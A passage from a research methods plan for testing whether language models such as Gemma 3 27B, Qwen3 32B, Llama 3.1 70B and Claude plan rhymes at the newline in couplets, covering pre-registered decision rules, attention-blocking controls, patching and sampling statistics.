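The order of work matters, because results from Claude could influence which tests the experimenter decides to trust:

1. Register the couplets, prefills, scoring program, main test and decision rule.
2. Match the open models on ordinary couplets.
3. Run the same tests on each model, with written reasoning switched off.
4. Repeat the patching on the couplets used in the tests.
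5. Drop any test that does not tell the models apart.
6. Check Claude's rhyming rate on the same first lines, then run the remaining tests on it.

The table compares two explanations of how a model prepares for a rhyme. The first says that a model can shape its line from the start only if it has moved information about the rhyme to the newline. The second says that it can do this just as well by looking back at the last word of the first line. The two explanations agree on what to expect from Gemma 3 27B and from Gemma 2 2B, so only results from the other two models can favor one over the other.

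| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, if the newline matters | Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, if it does not | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the rhyme, compare the first four words | Clear change | Little change | Clear change | Little change |
| Transplant an opening written for another rhyme | Large fall in rhymes | Small fall | Large fall | Small fall |
| Name the rhyme late | Fewer rhymes | Little difference | Fewer rhymes | Little difference |
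| Delete the first line and regenerate the ending | Above chance | Above chance | Above chance | Probably above chance |
| Choose rhymes that need "a" or "an" | Article shifts | Article shifts | Article shifts | Article may shift |

If even Gemma 3 27B shows no early effect, the test may be too insensitive, or the model may use its stored rhyme mostly near the end of the line. Either way, the test would not be useful for judging whether Claude has planned a rhyme by the newline.

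Transplanted openings make a good main test because they give one number per model, the fall in the rhyme rate. We could say the test tells the models apart if the fall is at least 10 percentage points larger in Gemma 3 27B than in both Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Both differences would also need 95% intervals that exclude zero, and both would need to exceed the gap between Gemma's base and chat versions. The test would fail if both intervals lay entirely between −10 and +10 points. Any other result would be inconclusive.

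The inconclusive category guards against a mistake Jacopin warns about, treating overlapping intervals as proof that two results are the same. In the earlier invented example, the rhyme rate fell from 92% to 71%. If two models both showed exactly this fall on 100 couplets, with one line per condition, the interval for the difference between their falls would be about ±15 points, too wide to call them equal. About 215 couplets would narrow it to ±10 points.

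The chance level needs checking too. Sion initially assumed that a method without information would get both members of a pair right 25% of the time. But a guesser who always gives the two members opposite answers is either right twice or wrong twice, so the rate can be 50%. Simulations exposed the error before the main data came in. For the couplets, the experimenter can repeatedly split one model's results into random halves, treat the halves as two models, and check that the rule almost never finds a difference between them.

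### Too few models, too many differences

Gemma 3 27B differs from Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B in its training data, its tokenizer and, especially from Llama, its size. Any of these could produce a gap in the text scores. If the newline had no effect on the scores and any ranking were equally likely, Gemma 3 27B would still come top of the four models 25% of the time. With Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B added, two of the six models would rely on the newline, and the chance of those two taking the top places would be

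1 / (6 × 5 / 2) = 1/15 ≈ 6.7%

Even a perfect separation of the six models would therefore be only moderate evidence.

A comparison within one model removes most of these differences. The experimenter can run the text tests on Gemma 3 27B as usual, then again with attention to the newline blocked. The model still rhymes well with the newline blocked, so the two sets of lines should be fairly easy to match. If a test gives the same result both times, it can't detect whether the model uses the newline. Blocking attention to the comma before the newline is a suitable control, because in *Where's the Plan?* patching at the comma had almost no effect on the rhyme.

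An experimenter can also make an open model improvise its rhymes. The experimenter blocks the model's attention to both the last word of the first line and the newline while it writes the first seven words of the second line, then restores it for the eighth. The model can still attend to the subject of the couplet, but the required rhyme can't influence the first seven words. If a test finds preparation for the rhyme in these lines, it is responding to something else.

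The opposite control is a line with a known plan. The experimenter names the ending in the prompt, lets the model write towards it, and deletes the label before running the regeneration test. If the test misses preparation here, a low score from Claude would be weak evidence that it doesn't plan. Even if the test passes this control, a low score doesn't prove that Claude had no plan. In one of Sion's experiments, the specified positive controls passed, but the method scored only 52.1%, against 50% for chance, and Sion does not conclude that the model lacked the information.

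### More couplets for the patching

*Where's the Plan?* has five pairs of first lines, and repeating the patching will take more. The pairs ending in "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", and "grief" and "pain" also suit the text tests, because their endings are close in meaning. The study appeared in 2026, too late for its examples to be in Haiku 4.5's training data. To reuse them as openings, the experimenter has to remove the second-line words that the researchers supplied.

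Adding couplets takes fairly little extra work. Ma and Rui estimate that patching needs between a tenth and a hundredth of the data that steering does. Testing 100 couplets with 20 lines for each would require 2,000 patched lines per model. As controls, the experimenter can replace the activity with zeros or with activity from an unrelated sentence. In *Where's the Plan?*, either replacement at the last word rarely produced the other prompt's rhyme.

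With enough couplets, the experimenter can check whether those most sensitive to newline patching in Gemma 3 27B also show the largest falls after transplanted openings. If they do, the text test is probably measuring something related to the newline. The difficulty of the rhyme could affect both results, so the experimenter should compare couplets with similar rhyme rates.

Patching also has to use the same prompt format as the text tests. The internal results for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B come from a short prompt beginning "A rhyming couplet:", while a chat request adds instructions and markers that could change how the model handles the rhyme. The software should stay the same too, because Jacopin saw one probability fall from 0.777 to 0.687 on identical weights after a software change.

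### Checking samples against exact probabilities

With an open model's token probabilities, an experimenter can calculate some results exactly and then see what samples alone would have suggested. For the first word of the second line, a simple measure of the difference between two prompts is

D = ½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|

where P(w) and Q(w) are the probabilities of word w after each prompt. D is 0 if the prompts have the same effect and 1 if they never lead to the same word.

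Estimates of this distance from samples tend to be too high. Suppose two prompts have the same effect, with ten equally likely first words. With 60 lines from each, the estimated D would average about 0.22 even though the true value is 0. With 600 lines from each, it would still average about 0.07. A permutation test for whether two prompts differ allows for this noise, but the raw estimate still overstates the size of any difference.

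Samples can also miss an internal change completely. In one of Jacopin's Qwen3 experiments, steering made a word 157 times as likely, but its probability was still only 0.0000045. The chance of seeing that word at least once in 1,000 samples is about 0.45%. Jacopin therefore reports absolute probabilities alongside ratios, and counts an effect as behavioural only when the word's probability reaches 10%.

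The regeneration test shows what Claude's missing probabilities cost. Let q be the exact probability that the word filling the gap in a given line has the right rhyme. One sampled ending per line gives only a hit or a miss, and its variance across lines is

Var(hit) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q)

where E is the average over lines. Scoring each line with q itself removes the first term. If q is 0.9 for half the lines and 0.3 for the other half, the variance falls from 0.24 to 0.09. One hundred lines scored this way are then as informative as about 267 lines with one sampled ending each.

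To measure how reliable the whole procedure is, the experimenter can run it on an open model as if that model were Claude, hiding the probabilities, excluding the rarest tokens as Claude's interface does, and drawing the planned number of lines. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often the rule gives the same result as it would on a very large sample. If the results differ in 200 repetitions, the planned sample is too small or the rule is too sensitive, and the experimenter can fix this before sending any requests to Claude.

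The error rate will apply only roughly to Claude. Claude may concentrate its probability on fewer rhymes than the open model does, which would make its endings less variable, and its watermark may make repeated lines less independent. Running the simulation on several open models gives a range of error rates, and the experimenter should plan for the highest.
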